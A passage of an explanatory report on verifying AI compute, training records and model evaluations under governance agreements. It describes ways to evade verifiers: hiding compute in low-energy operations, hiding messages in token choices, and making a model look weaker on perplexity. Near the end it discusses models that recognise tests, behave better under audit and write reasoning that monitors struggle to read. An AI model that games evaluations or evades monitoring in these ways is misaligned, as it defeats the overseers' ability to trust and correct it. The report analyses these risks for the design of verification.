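Estimating the number of operations from the energy used is the hardest part, because the energy per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an operation on Nvidia A100 chips took between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule even with the number format fixed, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. Multiplying zeros takes less energy because few transistors have to switch.

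A cheat can use this to hide work by running the declared operations on numbers that take little energy to process, letting the verifier assume they took more, and using the leftover energy for something else. The researchers built pairs of honest and dishonest runs that used the same total energy, and the dishonest runs contained hidden work equal to up to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity.

They also calculated the most a cheat could hide, given what else the verifier knows. The conditions in the table are cumulative. The last column applies the A100 percentages to 10,000 H100s only as an illustration, because the researchers have not extended the calculation to a cluster.

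| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 116% | 50 days |
| Energy use of the declared work, from running it again | 34% | 6 months |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the AI calculations they tested | 7.1% | 2.2 years |
| The chip's overhead is that of a working chip, not a cold one | 5.9% | 2.7 years |

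The first figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It is also pessimistic, since it assumes that hidden work uses as little electricity as multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing. The 34 per cent figure is optimistic because it requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and no reliable method of reading that from outside is in use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 100 per cent.

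Energy totals alone therefore support only very loose claims about how much computation a site did. They are more useful for showing that a site was nearly idle, since there is then little declared work that could conceal undeclared work.

### What "inference only" still rules out

Suppose these methods improve enough for a verifier to establish that a site does only inference. This would limit AI development less if much of that development now consists of inference.

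In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes successful approaches more likely. Making the attempts is inference, with the same prefill and decode phases as serving customers, as *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes. A power sensor could therefore correctly classify this work as inference even though it is part of training.

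The update's share of the work varies widely. In one method, from *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a training step lasted about 413 seconds, and the update took about ten of them. A developer could in principle do the other 403 seconds of work on 10,000 chips at an "inference only" site and the updates on about 250 similar chips elsewhere. Intelligence services might not find a hidden cluster that small. For a standard method, however, *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) counts six operations in the update for every four in generating and scoring the attempts, so the hidden site would have to do most of the calculation. The paper's own method updates the model on only 40 per cent of the attempts, which cuts the six operations to 2.4.

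The developer would also have to keep sending updated weights back to the inference site, because the attempts improve only as the model does. A rule against changing the weights at the site would obstruct this, but an electric-current sensor cannot show which weights a chip is using.

Training on saved outputs is another way around the rule. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning and saved all its outputs. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on only the last step's outputs, 0.1 per cent of the total. This reduced the copy's gap to the fully trained model on a set of logic puzzles from 71.9 percentage points to 0.9.

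They also found that one model's outputs can train another. An inference site could therefore run a strong, permitted model with fixed weights and produce synthetic data to train a forbidden one. The claim about the site and the declaration of the model would both be true. To prevent this, a rule would have to restrict how the operator uses the outputs, and the verifier would have to track them after they left the building.

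"Inference only" would still seriously restrict pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of making a model from scratch. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), most of the compute in that stage goes to forward and backward passes over fixed data. A developer cannot disguise that work as generating answers, so it would have to pre-train on chips outside the monitored sites.

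## Recomputing samples of declared work

A power sensor may show that a chip is training, but not which model it is training or on what data. To check claims about the model or the data, a verifier has to rerun part of the work. If a company declares that a certain model gave a certain answer, a trusted machine can give the same model the same prompt and compare the answers. If the company declares that a month of training turned one set of weights into another, the machine can rerun a few minutes of that training.

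Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original work, so the verifier reruns a random sample. Before the sample is picked, the prover commits to its records by handing over a hash of each. This stops the prover from rewriting records once it knows which ones the verifier has picked, because changing even one character changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different record with the same hash. The hash reveals almost nothing about the record, but the verifier can later demand the record and check that it matches.

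### From the cable to the verdict

The fullest design for such a system is *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which Naci Cankaya of MIRI published as a working draft in June 2026. It assumes that guards and sensors watch the data centre, so that data can get in and out only through known cables. A network tap on those cables hashes everything that passes. A customer's request would go through these steps:

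1. The request reaches a group of chips and the answer leaves by the same cable. The tap hashes both, along with all the other traffic, without interpreting any of it.
2. The hashes travel to the verifier along an optical fibre that also feeds a copy to the prover. The prover calculates the same hashes and can see that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The prover stores the traffic and writes an index of which hashes belong to which job.
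4. At any later date, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the model, and a description of the hardware and software that ran it.
5. Trusted machines check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the request and test whether it complied with the rules.
6. If the machines agree, they release a very short result. When all is well, this might be just the list of hashes they checked.

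The trusted machines form at least three small clusters. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. The clusters use different hardware and software, so a single flaw is less likely to affect them all. They sit inside the prover's data centre, cut off from every other network, and might fill only three server racks. Each cluster receives the same inputs, and nothing leaves until their outputs match.

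Within a cluster, fast commercial chips rerun the sampled work, and a much simpler device compares their answers with the ones the prover declared. The fast chips never receive the declared answers, so a tampered chip can't pass the test by repeating them. Securing this equipment against a rival state is a separate problem.

A prover that cannot produce data to match a hash has failed the check. If a rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree, they release nothing and someone has to investigate. A dishonest verifier could cause such faults on purpose to leak information one bit at a time, so the parties would agree on a maximum number of faults.

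Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a detailed design for the tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The tap would also scrub details such as packet timing that could carry hidden messages. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Monitoring inference requires a tap around each group of a few hundred chips. For training, the taps must surround a much larger group, possibly the whole cluster, or sit on the far faster cables inside the cluster.

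### How many samples are enough

If a share f of the records is false, the chance that a random sample of n records includes at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The same arithmetic applies to insiders who might report a violation.

| Samples | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
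| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

A sample of 3,000 records detects a given share of false records as well among ten billion requests as among a million. The working draft considers 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day. If 0.1 per cent of those records were false and all requests took equal compute, a cheat could divert 200 chips. Two hundred H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about ten weeks to perform 10^24 operations. With 3,000 fresh samples a day, the cheat would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught on each of those seventy or so days.

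These odds hold only if the prover cannot predict the sample and the check recognises every false record. If it recognised only half of them, the verifier would need about 6,000 samples instead of 3,000. The samples also have to be independent. The tap can't separate one job from the next, so without a good index the verifier may have to request whole stretches of traffic. If the false records are bunched together, checking a hundred neighbouring records is less likely to catch one than checking a hundred scattered records.

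The formula also leaves out false alarms. If 1 per cent of honest records failed the check and 0.1 per cent of all records were false, 3,000 samples would produce about 30 false alarms and three real detections. In addition, f measures how common false records are, not how much harm each one does. A verifier that samples 3,000 of 17 billion requests will almost certainly miss a single forbidden one.

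### Records of a training run

Researchers first worked out this kind of check for training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and that developers keep enough records to prove to inspectors which training run produced the snapshot. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) turned the record-keeping into a procedure and tested it.

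The developer hands over a transcript containing its data, its code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier picks two successive checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the declared data, and checks whether the resulting weights are close to the later one.

A dishonest developer might invent a transcript that leads to the real model but leaves out forbidden data. To make this harder, Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing any of the data then reshuffles all of it, so the developer can't arrange the data to steer training towards a chosen result. They also found that a model does unusually well on text it has just been trained on, so a verifier can test each checkpoint on a small sample of the data that supposedly came just before it. Sampling 1 per cent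 of the data would add about 1.3 per cent to the computation used for the training run, much less than retraining would.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained in 18 segments with a checkpoint after each.

| False transcript | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Two different runs joined together | The weights jump at the join, and the model shows no memory of earlier data |
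| Invented checkpoints to smooth over a jump | The memory test exposes them |
| Declared data that the developer never used | The memory test flags even small omissions |
| One segment with 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% more from another source | The memory test misses it, but the weights change suspiciously and retraining confirms it |
| A modest amount of extra data in a few segments | The methods would not detect it |

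The last row is the hardest case for a claim that a model saw only the declared data. The procedure doesn't suit reinforcement learning, because nobody can fix the order of the data before the model has generated it. The verifier in these experiments also had full access to the developer's secrets.

Finer records would make sampling more efficient. The run had 18,000 steps, divided into 18 segments. Rerunning three random segments would use a sixth of the original compute and have only a one-in-six chance of catching a cheat confined to one segment. If the developer could supply the weights for each step, and the cheat had altered all 1,000 steps in one segment, rerunning 53 random steps would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, using 0.3 per cent of the original compute.

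The difficulty is storage. According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 810 gigabytes. Eighteen thousand copies would take nearly 15 million gigabytes. The paper suggests keeping only the latest hundred or so copies and recreating earlier ones from occasional checkpoints when the verifier asks for them.

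A later paper, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), addresses the confidentiality problem. In its scheme, a service provider divides fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and inference into blocks and hashes each one. The customer's software then reruns selected blocks inside a protected area of a processor. Each block can be checked on its own, so many machines can share the checking.

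A developer can supply the true data and results that match on a rerun, and still deceive the verifier through its code. Baker and colleagues describe a "training" program that only loads finished weights hidden in its data, so a rerun would reproduce the result exactly. They propose that the verifier check that the code has the forward pass, backward pass and update of normal training.

### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

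Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (how many requests the chip processes together).

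A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and wrote 80 different answers.

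The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, which a cheating provider could exploit. It could save money by running a slightly degraded copy of the model, or hide a message in the choice between two almost equally likely words. Baker and colleagues propose that either the prover eliminate the sources of variation, possibly at considerable cost, or the verifier model the variation statistically. The statistical approach works only if the differences between honest runs are smaller than those that cheating causes.

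DiFR takes the statistical approach. The two sides use the same random seed, which fixes the random part of the model's token choices. The verifier runs the whole answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating it, and checks which token its copy would have produced at each point. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens match. Where they differ, the verifier measures how much higher its copy scored its own token than the one in the answer. It averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on runs it knows to be honest.

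Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this method could detect a model compressed to four bits per weight, a common way to cut costs. With 300 tokens, a run of the compressed model scored worse than an honest run in more than 99.9 per cent of comparisons. A version that compares the model's internal values needed only two tokens. Detection was harder when honest runs could come from either of two types of chip, because the threshold had to allow for differences between the chips. For one model with 30 billion parameters, the method still detected large changes but had trouble detecting a slight increase in the randomness of word choice.

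These figures measure how well DiFR detects particular, known changes, not how well it would detect someone cheating while staying just inside the threshold.

Eliminating the variation would remove that room. An early version of software that gives the same result for any batch size reduced a system's speed by about 20 per cent, though the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal slowdown from its own. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that recording the conditions may be enough, without controlling them. On rented Nvidia chips with ordinary software, results were identical to the last bit if five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the software, the number format, the division of work between chips and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per pass through the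 model.

The exception was some software for compressed models, which adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Switching to different software for the same model solved the problem.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so a verifier would not need the same chips as the prover. It correctly predicted every bit of a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. The program is not yet optimised for speed, and frontier models are much larger.

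If exact reruns work at that scale, any mismatch is a reason to investigate. Rounding errors could also help the verifier detect an unreported request, because adding a request to a batch often changes them. This doesn't always work, because some batch sizes gave identical results, and for long prompts the batch size often made no difference.

Training is harder to repeat exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that making it repeatable slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. For larger models, developers often split single calculations between chips, and the existing settings that make these calculations repeatable cut the data rate between the chips by 64 to 89 per cent.

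Prototypes are only beginning to combine these parts. Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo's account of the two projects includes no error rates, so the best measured rates still come from tests of single components, such as DiFR, rather than tests of a complete system under attack.

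### Proofs that need no rerun

A zero-knowledge proof could make the trusted clusters unnecessary. The prover attaches a short proof to a result, and the verifier can confirm within seconds that a particular calculation produced that result, without seeing the weights. To make the proof, the prover rewrites the calculation as a very large set of equations, commits to all the intermediate values and answers random questions about them. A prover that had invented the values would almost certainly get an answer wrong.

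Making the proof takes far more computation than the training itself. AI chips are fast partly because they use short, rounded numbers, but these proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, often with much longer numbers, and must cover every intermediate value. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the 2025 RAND paper put the overhead at about 500,000 times the computation of ordinary training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives a current figure of about 1,000 times for one step of fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Some of that improvement comes from the easier task, because this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on and leaves the main model fixed.

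For inference, Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The company Attestable has since reported 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that by mid-August 2026 Attestable had not said which proof system it used, so outsiders could not assess how hard its proofs would be to forge.

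Even the 15-minute proofs are practical if the verifier asks for them on only a small share of requests. The working draft calculates that 100 of the 200,000 chips it considers could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules. The draft estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance. However, most existing proofs still cover a whole-number version of the model, whose outputs can differ slightly from what the chips produced.

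*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that takes less computation than a full proof but gives less certainty, because it relies on statistical differences between models. The prover commits to all the intermediate values behind an answer, then reveals only a few of them, along random paths from the output back to the input.

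Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to extend sampled proofs to the pre-training of frontier models, using the chips' own rounded arithmetic. They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. That figure can't be compared directly with RAND's 500,000, because it covers the developer's extra work during training but not the work of making the proofs. They list thirteen unsolved problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, or models that use only part of their weights for each token, as many frontier models do.

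### Jobs that are not in the records

Reruns and proofs can only check work that the prover declares. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, and the prover truthfully declares the work of 8,000 but falsely claims that the rest are idle. The verifier could rerun every declared job without finding a fault, because f is zero. The other 2,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in a week and 10^26 in about two years. To detect this undeclared work, the verifier needs compute accounting, for example with power meters.

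Recomputation supports that accounting only if the declared jobs used as much compute as the prover says. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could exaggerate while still declaring correct outputs, for example by declaring the same job twice or by including pointless calculations that it never ran. They suggest searching for duplicates, inspecting the code and requiring intermediate values to match as well as outputs. They think pointless calculations would be the hardest to rule out.

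Network taps make an undeclared job less useful, because its results cannot openly leave by cable if declared work has to explain all the traffic leaving the site. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their tap would not directly prevent the secret job. Some information might also escape through radio signals or power lines. The working draft describes holding such leaks below a few thousand bits per second as much more realistic than stopping them completely.

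At 1,000 bits per second, 810 gigabytes of weights would take about 200 years to leak out, but a 1,000-character summary of a secret experiment's results would take eight seconds. Taps could therefore stop a prover from removing a secretly trained model much more reliably than from learning the results of secret research, but only at sites the verifier has found.

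## Testing models and certifying the results

Training records can show how a developer made a model, but governments usually care more about what the finished model can do. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that answers more than 20 per cent of a set of questions about making biological weapons, and an evaluator reports that a new model scored 15 per cent. People may read four different claims into that result. An outsider with ordinary access, who can only send questions and read the answers, can verify only the claim about the score.

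| Claim | What would settle it | Can ordinary access settle it now? |
|---|---|---|
| The model got this score | Asking the questions and marking the answers | Yes, within sampling error |
| The tested model is the one customers use | Matching customers' answers to the tested weights | Only roughly, by repeating the test after release |
| The score shows the model's full ability | Trying every way to get a better performance | No, the score is only a lower bound |
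| The model is safe | Predicting its behaviour in situations nobody has tested | No, though one bad result can refute the claim |

Sampling error matters when the score is close to the limit. If the model answered 15 of 100 questions correctly, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 23 per cent, so it might be over the limit. With 150 correct answers out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 13 and 17 per cent.

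After release, the evaluator can ask the public product the same questions. A large change in the score would show that the company had swapped the model. However, a company that recognises the evaluator's account could send the evaluator's questions to the tested model and everyone else's to another one. Rerunning a sample of customers' answers is a better check, but it requires the weights.

A low score is weak evidence of low ability. The model might do better with clearer instructions, a search engine, further training or more attempts. For example, a model that solves a task in 5 per cent of attempts will probably fail a single test, but it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Evaluators call the search for a model's best performance "elicitation". The developer usually knows best how to do it, but has little reason to help if a high score would block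 the release.

Even ordinary access before release depends on the developer's consent. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

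### Keeping the model and the questions private

Evaluators and developers both have secrets to protect. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer can read them and train a later model to answer them. If the developer hands over the model instead, the weights could leak.

Both sides can avoid this by sending their secrets to an enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that runs only the program they have agreed on. This is an application of Confidential Computing. In 2024, the UK institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried it on a small scale. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

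1. The institute and Anthropic each set up a server for their private material. They also supplied a mock version with the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test program, and submitted it with rules about what could go in and come out.
3. Both organisations read the program and signed it. They could also ask Nvidia's and Microsoft's "attestation" services to confirm that the enclave had the expected hardware and software.
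4. The servers sent the model and the questions, encrypted, to an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that. Trask and colleagues therefore think it is more important to speed up the approval process than the computing.

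The pilot protected no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for an Anthropic model, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. The result gave no evidence about dangerous abilities, but the pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it this way.

They still had to trust several things. The guarantee depends on a key inside the chip, so it fails if someone can extract the key or break the enclave. The parties also have to trust whoever runs the attestation service, though Trask and colleagues point out that this need not be Nvidia or Microsoft. The parties have to trust their own reviewers too, because a test program could be written to leak secrets through its results. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which a company would want to hide in a real test. In a larger cluster, the timing of messages between chips might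 reveal more.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later test that used real secrets. Two evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined makes PySyft, the software used in the test, so it has an interest in the result. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides.

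This method supports the claim about the score well, because the developer cannot prepare for questions it has never seen. But the secrecy also makes it easier for the developer to load the wrong model. To prevent that, the enclave could release a hash of the weights along with the score, and the verifier could later check that the public product runs on weights with the same hash. The verifier would then have evidence for the score and the model's identity, but not for the model's full ability or its safety.

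### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly in late 2026 about whether a single measurement could capture a model's ability well enough to base a limit on it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed using a measure called perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

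Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the broader case for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with proof of adequate safeguards before each step. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, considered this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is fair if developers can adjust the numerical limits and the safeguards as they go, but too harsh if they fix both in advance.

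Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The evaluator runs a text through the model and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N predicted tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p)

where log is the natural logarithm. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model sees the first word and has to predict the other three, and gives them these invented probabilities:

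| Next word | p | log p |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| like | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | −3.91 |

The logarithms add up to about −6.91, and their average is −2.30. The perplexity is exp(2.30), or 10, so the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely words. A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.16 would have a perplexity of 5. Companies usually publish the log-perplexity, also called the loss, which is 2.30 for the first model and 1.61 for the second.

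According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on code from its own codebase. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. An unreleased model from November had reached 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

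*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a note for METR, estimates that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the older rate.

Perplexity is useful to a verifier because the calculation is short and repeatable, and the model makes so many predictions on a long text that sampling error is small. An evaluator could keep the text private and run the calculation in an enclave. But perplexity measures the raw model, before reinforcement learning turns it into a product, and customers normally can't access that version. The developer would have to provide it, and could provide an earlier, weaker copy unless training records tied the tested copy to the finished model.

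### Abilities that perplexity misses

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with the company's own loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart) reported the figures in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss was 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026.

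*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. These numbers therefore do not show that Claude predicts text better than OpenAI's models.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of finished models. The table shows those scores beside the losses.

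| Model | Loss, on its developer's own scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The two Claude models have the same loss but are more than ten points apart.

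Ivanov estimated the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using 19 models with public weights. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A limit on perplexity would therefore have slowed progress by about half at most (the 95 per cent interval runs from a quarter to about two-thirds). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit led their developers to put more effort into other methods.

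Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness, and the proposal allowed for other measurements alongside perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that the omission makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful. They would support a perplexity limit with a reasonable third party as judge. But they also think today's raw models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

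### Making a model look worse

Developers normally want high test scores, so evaluators guard against inflated ones. A ceiling on ability gives developers a reason to score low instead. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives the tokens with that letter a probability of zero.

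A developer would not have to go that far. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of exp(−100). This alone would add about 0.1 to the average loss. The loss of OpenAI's November model would rise from 0.732 to about 0.83, making it appear weaker than its released predecessor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761.

An auditor would notice that trick, but others are harder to judge. According to 机器之心's account, Kaplan's examples include changing how training winds down, adding other training objectives, and using a format that differs from the test data. A developer might do any of these for legitimate reasons. Kaplan argues that a worse loss does the company almost no harm, since customers do not pay for a low loss, whereas a company that wanted a lower capability score would have to make its product worse or lie.

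The result also depends on how the text is split into tokens. If another system splits "chocolate" into two tokens, and the model is certain of the second once it has seen the first, the logarithms in the example still add up to −6.91. But they are now averaged over four tokens instead of three, so the perplexity drops from 10 to 5.6. Evaluators can correct for this, as Ivanov did. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that differences in data and training methods also make scores hard to compare between companies.

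Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. This is much more intrusive than calculating one number. They also doubt that auditors could always tell what counts as cheating, for example if a company switched to training its model to predict several tokens at a time.

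### When the rule holds and the purpose fails

Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree on what a limit is for. Kaplan wants to avoid AI systems improving their successors without human oversight, and Pachocki wants developers to understand their models before making much stronger ones. Perplexity is only a proxy for either goal, so models could keep getting better at AI research even if a verifier confirmed to three decimal places that every company had obeyed a perplexity limit.

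Limits on training compute have the same problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 training operations to define a frontier model, but 机器之心 reports a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, in many cases far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, because better methods now contribute more than bigger runs. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 operations.

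A lower threshold would help for a while. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year (an assumed rate), a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. Even if the verifier measured compute perfectly, the threshold would cover a shrinking share of the models it was meant to cover.

Kaplan's third drawback is that companies with a cap on pre-training would probably do more reinforcement learning, which can be riskier. This method rewards a model for scoring well. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for it, and a mistake in one can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended goal. Larsen and colleagues worry more that developers would keep finding better methods during a pause, and could catch up very quickly once the limit was lifted or someone broke it. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research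 into better methods too, but small experiments are among the hardest things to detect.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track finished models' capability scores, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures suit the purpose better, but outsiders can verify them less precisely. In its audit of Anthropic, METR could only narrow the overall speed-up to between about 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access to embedded evaluators, who would work inside the companies and test unreleased models. That should improve the evidence, at least for a government that trusts the evaluators.

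### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to cut their emissions only under test conditions, but a language model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

Suppose a model would do something dangerous in one real task out of 1,000. An evaluator who ran 3,000 realistic tests would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the model recognised 90 per cent of the tests as tests and behaved well in those, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. If it recognised all of them, more tests would not help.

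Anthropic's own evidence shows how a model's awareness of being tested can make a result hard to interpret. To support the argument that stronger raw models are easier to make safe, Kaplan published scores from an automated audit of four models, in which a lower score means less misbehaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the strongest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness that it was in a test. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary because the model may have behaved better only during the audit.

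Looking inside the model does not yet avoid the problem. A verifier with the weights can confirm every number in them but cannot simply read the model's abilities or intentions from those numbers. Pachocki contrasts ordinary software with a "less interpretable process" that trains a predictor on a very large amount of data. Researchers in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, can find patterns that correspond to some concepts and trace parts of some calculations, but they cannot yet show that a dangerous ability or a tendency to deceive is absent. A detector built from known examples of deception might flag a suspicious model, but it could miss kinds of deception that the examples did not cover.

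Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it. This is useful evidence, but it may become less reliable as models improve. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that models could do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss fell, and that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too.

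Pachocki's limits would rise only when developers understood their models well enough. An outsider would then have to verify that understanding, and there is no agreed test for it.

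## Making chips and measuring devices trustworthy to a rival

Most technical checks rely on a device to report a result, so the result is only as trustworthy as the device. If a prover altered the power meter at a 100 MW site to read 5 per cent low, it could hide 5 MW, enough to run about 4,200 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would perform 10^24 operations in three and a half days. The prover also has reason to distrust the equipment. A network tap handles all the traffic on a cable, possibly including model weights, so a verifier could steal them by secretly modifying the tap.

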